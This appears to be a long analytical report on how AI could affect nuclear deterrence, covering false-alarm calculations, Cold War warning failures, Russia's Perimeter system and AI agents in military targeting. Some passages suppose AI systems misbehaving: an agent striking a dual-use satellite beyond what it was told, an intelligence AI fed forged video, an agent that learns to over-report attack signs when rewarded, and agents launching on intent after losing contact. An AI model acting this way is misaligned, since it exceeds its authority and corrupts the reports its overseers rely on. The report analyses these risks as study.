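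Schelling found that between two calculating players, worrying about the other side's worries does not gradually raise the danger of war. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake even after choosing to wait. If that chance is 20% for each side, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 on average and choosing to attack 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. War becomes certain once the chance passes 50%, but until then the players' worries about each other add nothing to the danger.

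If real crises are anything like this, even a small effect of AI could matter a great deal near the threshold, while a large effect might make no difference far below it.

### Less time to decide, or more

Armed forces want AI partly to act faster than an opponent. Horowitz describes how this speed could put pressure on nuclear decisions even if nuclear forces used no AI. Leaders who thought they could lose a conventional war within hours might fear losing the chance to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. Haste also makes people rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

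Horowitz replies that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional wars that quickly go badly, so a rapid defeat wouldn't necessarily undermine deterrence. AI that recognized a launch sooner could also give leaders more time to decide.

On Blair's timeline, software that instantly did all of the warning teams' work would save about three minutes, which is a lot for a president who has seven or eight. It could not make radar confirmation come sooner, because the missiles must first come within the radars' view.

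How a government uses those minutes matters as much as their number. It could consult more people, as Hays suggests, or it could decide that faster warning makes launch on warning practical and start to rely on that policy.

Researchers could test part of this in exercises by giving the same simulated attack to similar teams of officers, some with the software and some without, and comparing how long they take and how often they are wrong. It would be much harder to learn whether a real president would spend the extra time thinking.

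### How much an alarm should count

Warning software can be wrong because it learned from simulated attacks rather than real ones or, as Horowitz points out, because a hacker has tampered with it or fed it false signals. A government that trusted the system might also cut the number of officers who could question it. In 1979, a training tape got into an American warning computer. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that an AI combining every warning sensor would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains all the data that an attack would produce, so recognizing it requires other information.

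How far to trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Take an invented system that detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack. The length of a period doesn't matter here. The chance that an alarm is real is

(prior × 0.99) / (prior × 0.99 + (1 − prior) × 0.0001)

where the prior is the chance of an attack in that period before the alarm. The table gives the results as counts over 100 million periods. Its last two rows count only the cases in which two warning channels, such as satellites and radars, both report an attack.

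| Prior chance of attack | Warning | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One channel | 99 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One channel | 99,000 | About 10,000 | About 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Two independent channels | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Two channels with a shared AI layer | 98 | About 5,000 | About 2% |

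The first two rows describe the same equipment giving the same signal. A belief of 1% is far below both strike thresholds calculated earlier, and 91% is above both, although the consequences would differ if missiles were already in the air. An intelligence system that wrongly convinces officials that war is near can therefore be as dangerous as a faulty sensor.

Two independent channels work well because they rarely make the same mistake at the same time. In the last row, both channels pass through the same AI software, and the second channel repeats half of the first one's false alarms, so a second alarm adds almost no evidence. Officers who don't know about the shared software will be 99% sure of an attack when they should be 2% sure.

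The American rule that two sensors must work on different physical principles would still be satisfied if one company's program cleaned up the data from both, or if two programs had learned from the same simulated attacks. Either arrangement would create what CNAS calls a single point of failure.

AI could also improve warning. If it cut the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000, a single alarm in the one-in-a-million case would be real about 9% of the time. That is still low, but there would be a tenth as many false alarms. A program with its own data and methods could help more as an additional independent check. Saalman cites a 2022 article in which an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could reduce misjudgment by making early warning more reliable.

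Horowitz doubts that armed forces would rush to automate nuclear warning, since they test critical systems strictly and want them to work. They could also trust automation too little and ignore good software that would have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz sees some value in slightly too much distrust, because it reduces the risk of automation bias.

Engineers can measure much of what goes into this calculation. Every alarm in peacetime is false, so false alarms are easy to count, though confirming a rate as low as one in 10,000 takes a long time. Engineers can also feed the same fault into both channels to see whether both fail. Missile tests provide some data on detection, but they don't resemble a mass attack. The prior probability of an attack is the least certain input because there have been no nuclear attacks between nuclear-armed states to base an estimate on.

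### Finding hidden forces, and hiding them

A state that thinks it could lose its second-strike force may feel it has to use its weapons first. Horowitz describes how AI might create that fear. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while software almost immediately combined their images with other intelligence. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect missile submarines on their way out. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to train AI to track better than people can.

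After locating the launchers, an attacker still has to track them all at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, five survive on average and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%. Even with a 99% chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37%.

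Submarines are hard to track for other reasons. Small underwater vehicles have little room for batteries and can't easily send data through water, and watching even a narrow passage would take a great many sensors. Horowitz concedes that these replies depend on how fast the technology improves. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, but better software helps less with the limits on batteries and underwater communication.

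AI can also help the side that is hiding. The researcher Edward Geist develops this argument furthest. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he contends that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, Geist thinks that the basic limits of reasoning under uncertainty put total awareness out of reach. His "fog-of-war machines" are deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and tricks against radar. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents this as a reason nuclear deterrence might hold.

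Much of this extends ordinary military practice. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Russia and Ukraine both use decoys that imitate the heat, radar and visual signatures of real equipment. It suggests that underwater drones could similarly imitate missile submarines. If an attacker can't tell 100 launchers from 400 decoys, it has to aim at 500 targets.

But deception could also make a crisis worse. Each side wants to hide where its weapons are while convincing the enemy that it isn't about to use them. Fake images or signals that protect a submarine might also corrupt the warning data that would have shown the enemy that no attack was coming. According to the Modern War Institute essay, uncertainty about the nuclear balance is likely to encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but also to make a first strike less tempting, since the attacker couldn't be confident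 of success. It quotes Geist's view that the consequences of a world dominated by deception are "far from obvious".

A state can also protect its forces from attack without deceiving anyone. Schelling calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. According to Saalman, the 2018 Tsinghua University report similarly said that a country worried about AI could strengthen its missile silos. Uncrewed bombers or submarines that stayed out for months might be harder to destroy than ones that return to base often, which could help a country with few weapons. But nobody would be on board to notice if something went wrong. Horowitz expects most states to avoid them for that reason. He quotes General Robin Rand, who said "I like the man in the loop" about the American B-21 bomber in 2016.

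States can test how well AI finds submarines and launchers by hunting their own in exercises. They will probably keep the results secret, so how safe a rival feels will depend on its guess about them.

### Shared sensors and satellites

Lin thinks nuclear war is more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one. Conventional forces also share equipment with nuclear ones. Lin imagines an AI, well outside NC3, with authority to attack satellites that help aim conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the state that loses them could conclude that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike.

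An AI agent ordered to disrupt an enemy's surveillance might attack 30 systems in an hour without having been told that one of them also carries missile warnings. Human planners could make the same mistake, but AI can act faster and on more targets. An officer who reviewed a shorter list over a day might ask whether any of the systems had another use.

Militaries could reduce this risk by giving the software a list of systems it must never attack. Software could apply such a list more consistently than tired staff do. But the list would be reliable only if the attacker knew which satellites have nuclear roles, and governments have reasons to keep that secret. CNAS recommends that the United States use AI to make its own space systems and computer networks more resilient, partly so that an enemy gains less by attacking them. A state that could lose several satellites and still detect missiles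 would have less reason to panic at the loss of one.

Testers can easily check in simulation whether an agent obeys a prohibited-target list, including when a target is mislabeled or the order is ambiguous. Predictions of how the other government would interpret the loss of a satellite in wartime are mostly guesswork, though war games can help by showing which interpretations occur to experienced officials.

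### Machines that react to each other

Schelling's calculating players did not frighten each other into war, but they could once each had an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real attack or mistake something harmless, like a seagull, for a bomber. Spending more on the system can reduce both kinds of error. With a given system, however, responding on less evidence means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms.

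A government that thinks the danger has grown may sensibly demand less evidence of an attack before it strikes. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival faces more danger and lowers its own standard of evidence. Schelling compared this to the nervousness of a householder and a burglar who each fear the other will shoot first, but here the cycle comes from rational adjustments to a machine.

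As a hypothetical example, suppose each side's chance of attacking in a crisis is 1%, for an attack by mistake, plus *k* times the other side's chance, where *k* is how strongly it reacts to the other side. If *k* is 0.5 for both, they settle at 2% each. If it is 0.9, they settle at 10%. If it is 1 or more, the chances keep rising until the model breaks down. In Schelling's more general version, the process is stable if the two sides' *k* values multiply to less than 1. One side's restraint can therefore keep the process stable even if the other side's *k* is above 1. For example, if a jumpy state with a *k* of 1.5 faced a calm one with a *k* of 0.5, the jumpy state would settle at 10% and the calm one at 6%.

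AI could make these adjustments in seconds, before any official had noticed the first. But where the process settles depends on how strongly each system reacts to the other (*k*), not on how fast. Designers can choose *k*, and could set it to zero by fixing the standard of evidence and allowing only people to change that standard. A machine might then be steadier than a frightened officer. Horowitz observes that leaders dislike restricting their own options in a crisis, which suggests that many governments would want this kind of limit.

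A state can't see how sensitive its rival's alert system is, and in software the setting may be a single number that an operator can change without moving a missile. Schelling noted that two states would both gain from agreeing to less sensitive alert systems, but could hardly enforce the agreement, because so much depends on how each would interpret future evidence. He suggested that the richer state might instead pay to improve the poorer state's warning system. That may not help either, since some improvements in warning could lead a state to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

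The claim that rival AI systems could react to each other's alert levels is among the more testable in the field. Researchers can connect two systems in a simulation, raise the alert level of one and measure how much the other responds. Experiments that put language models in charge of rival states are an early version of this test, although the models are not real command systems.

### A third party provokes the war

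In a catalytic nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. The idea dates from the Cold War, when the main fear was that a smaller nuclear power would set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Schelling credited the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns with an analysis of it in 1959. It must be unclear who carried out the provocation, so that each victim can blame the other.

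*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) argues that AI, cyberattacks and drones make it more plausible and cheaper for a third party to provoke a nuclear war between other states. In 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defense ministry said the report was false, and the exchange did not escalate.

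Johnson gives three fictional examples of how it could go further. In each, a government attacks because it thinks it is about to be attacked. In the first, a non-state group attacks two rivals' computers and makes each believe the other did it. In the second, someone floods the internet with fake satellite images of mobile missile launchers leaving their bases. In the third, hackers leak a forged video into the AI system that one side uses to sort intelligence. The video shows the other side's generals planning a surprise attack.

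Much would have to go wrong before a forged video led to a nuclear launch. The target could normally check the story using satellites, intercepted messages and diplomats. Johnson accepts that software might expose a forgery in time, or that the accused state might reassure its rival privately. He also thinks an attack on early-warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to make it easier. No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, but that is limited reassurance because these tools didn't exist for most of the nuclear age.

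The alarm calculation suggests that a forger could do harm more easily than by convincingly faking an attack. The forgery might only have to persuade officials that the chance of an attack in the next period is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. If a sensor then gave a false alarm, officials would think it 91% likely to be real, when the correct figure was still 1%. The forger would need luck, but would not have to break into any nuclear system.

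Governments could test how quickly their analysts identify forgeries and trace cyberattacks, and whether AI helps analysts more than it helps forgers. Survivable forces also offer protection because, as Schelling argued, a state that is confident it can strike back has less need to react quickly to information that may be false.

### Knowing the other side better

Schelling pointed out that a state with no plans for a surprise attack should want its enemy to know that. President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union fly over each other's territory, relied on the same reasoning. AI could make this kind of reassurance easier. Software that checks thousands of images a day might show that an enemy's bombers are still parked and its launchers still in their garrisons, which lowers *p*. Some of the Chinese scholars Saalman cites also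 think AI could help inspectors verify disarmament agreements.

An attacker can also use an image of a launcher in its garrison to target it. Better surveillance can therefore lower both *p* and *a*, and whether it helps depends on which falls further. Suppose *a* falls from 60 to 30 while *b* stays at 100. The government is safer only if the images reduce its fear of attack by more than the lower threshold increases its temptation to strike. Counting parked bombers once a day provides much of the reassurance of continuous tracking but is far less useful for an attack, because the count is soon out of date.

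AI might also help a government understand how an enemy thinks. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants the Pentagon to build models of Chinese decision-making that include profiles of individual leaders. In a made-up example, such a model predicts how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. It gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

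Peters would treat the result as one input among several and leave decisions to people. Peters argues that if models predict an enemy's reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use them. That condition is hard to verify for an unprecedented attack. Forecasters can test a model on trade disputes, military exercises and border incidents, where there are many outcomes to compare with its predictions. But the United States has never destroyed a Chinese naval base, so there is no such outcome to compare. A model could do well on ordinary events and still be badly wrong about that attack, and a figure like 10% would look just as precise whether the model was right or wrong.

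The model could still be useful without the percentages. It might identify that an attack on a certain base would also cut a nuclear communications link, or list responses that the planners hadn't considered. Staff could check such suggestions themselves.

### Which governments would take the risk

Lin offers a way to tell safer uses of AI from riskier ones. A use is lower-risk if little depends on it, businesses already want something similar, and people have time to review the results and a clear standard for judging them. It also helps if operators can isolate the system when it fails and limit the damage. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while assessing a missile warning in three minutes meets hardly any.

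Horowitz expects governments to differ in how far they go beyond the safer uses of AI. The more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less reason it has to accept unreliable AI for the sake of speed. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to accept it. Authoritarian leaders may also see AI as a way to depend on fewer soldiers who might disobey an order. The Modern War Institute essay cites North Korea's 2022 statement that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". This could mean that a machine would launch the strike or that officers would do so under standing orders.

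Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest early on, when a technology is new and people expect more of it than it can do. They may then distrust it too much before experience gives them a more accurate view. The worst case would be a system that is good enough to impress commanders but still fails in unfamiliar conditions.

In principle, researchers could test the prediction about second-strike forces by comparing what the nine nuclear-armed states adopt, but nine is a small sample and most of these states disclose very little. Russia already fits the prediction poorly, because it has a large and varied nuclear force yet has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are weaker. That is plausible, but the theory is harder to disprove if either nuclear or conventional weakness can explain a state's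 interest in these weapons.

If Horowitz is right, the effects described above can also reinforce one another. If American AI got much better at tracking North Korean missile launchers, American leaders might feel safer, but North Korea would have more reason to let a machine make part of its launch decision. A false alarm in Pyongyang would then be more dangerous to everyone, including the United States.

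## Cold War false alarms and automated retaliation

American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms of attack during the Cold War, and a Russian system gave at least one afterward. These false alarms are the closest thing to a field test of how people respond to a warning of incoming nuclear missiles.

### A test attack on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, the last stage before a conference that includes the president.

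In a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within a minute that the sensor data did not match the displays. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. By Brown's account, the conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

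By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the false alarm and had access to the records, but he also had reasons to reassure the president.

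NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack when the simulated data reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. After the alarm, it got a separate test center for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

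### A faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, since they would have only minutes to escape a real attack.

The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, records that 12 minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screens began showing 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first alarm. By then the Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off, although NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack.

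In their report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) found that every command post had recognized within minutes that the alert was false. No sensor had detected a missile, and the missile counts displayed followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the altered messages. When they ran the same equipment on June 6 to find the fault, the alarm recurred and bomber crews started their engines again.

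In both 1979 and 1980, officers could compare NORAD's processed warning with data that came straight from some of the sensors. This mattered most in 1979, because a simulated attack looks much more plausible than the random 2s displayed in 1980. Officers would lose this check if a shared AI layer processed all the sensor data before they saw any of it.

Gates's memoir, quoted by the National Security Archive, describes how a 3 a.m. phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates the false alarm to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. In either case, Brzezinski believed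 an attack was underway when officers with access to the sensor data already doubted it.

False indications were routine. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the stage involving the president. The practice helped officers recognize errors, but Brown worried that repeated false alarms could lead them to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that arrived just after the faulty data.

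### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. It eventually reported five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the warning bunker south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were already very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people.

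Petrov told Forden, Podvig and Postol that he was in shock for about 15 seconds (*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, 2001). He decided in under five minutes that the alarm was false. According to RFE/RL, he thought it odd that an American attack would begin with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars were not confirming the launches. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because the radars could detect missiles only later in flight.

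Petrov knew the software unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as an engineer who spent most of his time refining it, and says the system entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. A satellite turned out to have caused the false alarm.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people imagine someone like Petrov as the human in the loop. Keating also repeats the common story that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. By Petrov's own account, the system had already alerted the general staff automatically, and he told them that the alarm was false.

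Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war depends on what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported the warning as real. The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived, so a satellite warning alone might not have led to a launch. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false, but his reasoning would not have worked against every attack. Soviet leaders feared a small first strike on the leadership itself, which might have looked much like the five missiles in the warning.

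### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket to study the northern lights. It reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometers, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the rocket looked to Russian radar crews like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached the crews.

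The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the portable equipment for authorizing a launch. A real missile from a nearby submarine might have left 15 minutes or less to respond. Officials in Moscow quickly realized the mistake and stood down, according to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020).

Experts disagree about how dangerous this was. The BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) quotes the military adviser Peter Pry, who wrote that no leader of a nuclear power had ever opened a nuclear briefcase in response to a perceived real threat before. The arms control researcher Pavel Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, saw no danger at all. The documents that might settle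 the disagreement are not public. Nobody disputes that the notice failed to reach the radar crews, a failure that better radar would not have prevented.

### RYAN and the search for a first strike

The KGB's RYAN program, which began in 1981, tried to predict an American attack before anyone launched anything, a harder task than that of any missile warning system. Its name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes it as the largest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. It is the closest precedent for using software to judge whether an adversary intends to start a nuclear war.

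Much of the public evidence about the Soviet computer model comes from a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's description of a database with "over 40,000 weighted elements". The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB experts considered 60 percent safe and anything under 40 percent dangerously weak, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent. The figure was an estimate of how tempting a first strike might look to the United States, so it could keep falling even if nobody in Washington was planning one.

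The KGB also collected signs of actual preparations. According to *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), intelligence officers abroad received one or two tasks in each of five areas: politics, the military, the economy, civil defense and the intelligence services. They had to report every month, and immediately in some cases. The KGB had set aside 300 posts for the work.

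KGB officials saw some weaknesses in this approach. General Shapkin, who led their delegation, warned against being misled by a large number of indicators. About a third of the West's nuclear forces were always on high alert, so a real attack might need few visible preparations. Shapkin therefore wanted a list of only the steps that a surprise attack would require. Officers abroad did not see the list, partly so they would not send back stock phrases.

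The monthly reports still created a bad incentive, because an officer with nothing alarming to report could look lazy or badly informed. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that colleagues there sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe.

As a made-up example, suppose that officials work unusually late at a defense ministry in 10% of ordinary months and in 60% of the months before a war. An honest report of late work is six times as likely in a month before a war as in an ordinary month. If officers report late work every month because headquarters expects them to, the report doesn't help predict war, but a model that gives it a fixed weight will still count it as a sign of war. A more powerful model would not help unless it could detect the habit. An AI agent might notice that one office never reports a quiet month, but it could develop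 the same habit if its operators rewarded it for finding signs of an attack.

Historians disagree about how much RYAN mattered. In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The board also thought the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the computer model during the scare. Skeptics such as the historian Simon Miles argue that the exercise did not bring the two sides close to nuclear war.

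The Stasi note gives some support to the skeptics. In August 1984, nine months after the exercise, the KGB had only just created a division to coordinate RYAN, and its experts were still discussing how to keep computer projects from failing. The KGB may have had a working model of the balance of power long before it could process its officers' reports by computer. It is still uncertain whether the model or the computerized reporting changed what Soviet leaders did.

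### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them and cut their links to the missiles before they could order retaliation. Perimeter was their answer. Accounts differ in detail, but the National Security Archive, former Soviet officers and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a sequence roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
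2. The system monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions and checked whether it could still contact the leadership.
3. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leaders, it passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a deep bunker.
4. The crew could then fire special command rockets.
5. In flight, the rockets transmitted launch orders to the intercontinental missiles in their silos.

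Steps 2, 3 and 5 were automatic, while people carried out steps 1 and 4. Perimeter was therefore a dead hand with a human in the loop. But the crew would have had much less information than the American officers of 1980, who could call NORAD and check other sensors. The crew would receive authority only after losing contact with the people best able to tell them whether the war was real. It is also unclear whether their orders left them any choice. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was troubled to learn how few people would control a launch and how much of the system was automatic, according to a book by the journalist David Hoffman that the National Security Archive cites.

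A dead hand could relieve the pressure to launch on warning. When a leader has ten minutes to respond to an alarm that may be false, waiting risks leaving nobody alive to order retaliation. A leader with a dead hand can switch it on and wait, because its crew can still retaliate if the alarm is real and the leader is killed. If the alarm is false, no warheads land and the system does nothing, so a satellite error like the one Petrov faced could not trigger it by itself.

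A dead hand protects only the order to retaliate, not the missiles, so it helps most when a state already has a survivable second-strike force. It could also trigger retaliation by mistake, for example if one weapon exploded by accident while communications were down.

Perimeter's purpose and rough design are fairly well established, but its present condition is not. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that the system may have operated as late as the early 1990s, and that only Russian records could show how it developed after that. Sergei Karakayev, who commands Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was still on duty, but outsiders have no good way to check. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state could gain from bluffing about an automated launch system, since it might frighten its enemies without the risks of having one.

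### Human judgment as a safeguard

People recognized the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 in time. In the two American cases, in 1979 and 1980, they did so largely by comparing NORAD's warning with sensor data, which a simple program could also have done. These cases are strong evidence against launching automatically on a single processed warning, but much weaker evidence that a person is better than a well-designed automatic check.

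Petrov's case is better evidence of human judgment, because he had an idea of what a first strike would look like and noticed that the alarm did not fit. But he was also an engineer who knew the system's faults, and another officer on duty that night might have trusted it. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate. The notice about the Norwegian rocket probably went astray because of a bureaucratic mistake, and NORAD ran its 1979 test on a live system because it lacked the money for a separate one.

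None of the four alarms came during a direct military confrontation. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that American officers might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. The same signal is far more believable when officials already expect war, as the false-alarm calculation in the previous section showed. False warnings did occur during the Cuban missile crisis, but they stayed almost unknown for many years.

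The published records are still incomplete. The 1980 Senate report listed an alarm from October 3, 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* revealed only in 2022 that Brzezinski's military assistant had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". Much less is public about Soviet and Russian alarms, and almost nothing about alarms in the other seven nuclear-armed states.

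All four American threat assessment conferences ended without a nuclear launch, but four cases are too few to show how low the risk was. If each had carried a 50% chance of a launch, there would still have been about a 6% chance that all four ended without one. The real risk was surely far lower than 50%. The 147 lesser conferences put a tighter limit on the risk per conference. If each had carried a 2% chance of a launch, there would have been only about a 5% chance that none led to one. But at roughly 100 such conferences a year, even a 2% risk would have made a launch within a year very likely. The record is also subject to selection bias, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war might have left few people to study it.

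The machines also differed from present AI. The chip that failed in 1980 produced nonsense, which helped officers recognize the error. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment is right. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* adds that safety reviewers may no longer be able to assume that a system behaves largely as designed. A language model reading the Pentagon's screens in 1980 might have pointed out at once that 220 missiles could not have landed unnoticed, or it might have written a convincing explanation of why the sensors had missed them.

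## AI agents in military planning and intelligence

Outsiders know much more about AI in conventional military work than in nuclear command. Most of the recent evidence comes from the American war with Iran in 2026, when US forces used AI to analyze intelligence and select targets. None of it comes from a nuclear crisis, but some of the same software produces reports that could reach a president's advisers during one.

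### Maven and the newer agent tools

The best-known American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's computer-vision program. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, describes a disputed decision to build a much broader system, a shared digital map of the battlefield that included AI.

By the time of the Iran war, Maven also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, according to an NPR transcript reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*.

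AI agents would take over more of the steps in military planning. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such tool, though the speed in the title is a goal, not a measured result. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it. In the autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI, according to Keating.

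Suppose a commander asks an agent for ways to stop missile launches from an enemy base. The agent takes in recent images, the positions of friendly aircraft and a list of protected sites. It searches for launchers, drops those too close to a hospital, matches the rest to aircraft and weapons, and offers four plans. The commander picks one. Nobody has approved the agent's decision to trust a three-week-old image, or to drop a fifth plan, unless its designers made it stop and ask. Getting the plans in seconds leaves more time to check these decisions, but that helps only if the commander uses the time to check them.

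Military staff still have to learn when to rely on agents. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with agents. Ordinary chatbots have spread faster. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, reached 1.5 million users in six months.

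Nichols wants the military to treat agents as subordinates. Commanders would give agents a mission, test them on real tasks and take responsibility for what they do. Commanders would learn how far to trust an agent partly by watching how it performs when it cannot contact them. Nichols's own agents are a hobby project that searches for underpriced computer hardware, so the essay is an argument rather than evidence of military use. The idea also transfers badly to nuclear weapons, because an agent with the power to launch on its commander's intent after losing contact would be a "dead hand", a system that can launch without a final human order.

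Nichols does point to a real difficulty in judging agents. In tests by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed both attempts at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders normally expect a subordinate who can do a hard job to manage an easy one, but they can't safely assume this of an agent.

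### The Chinese ship

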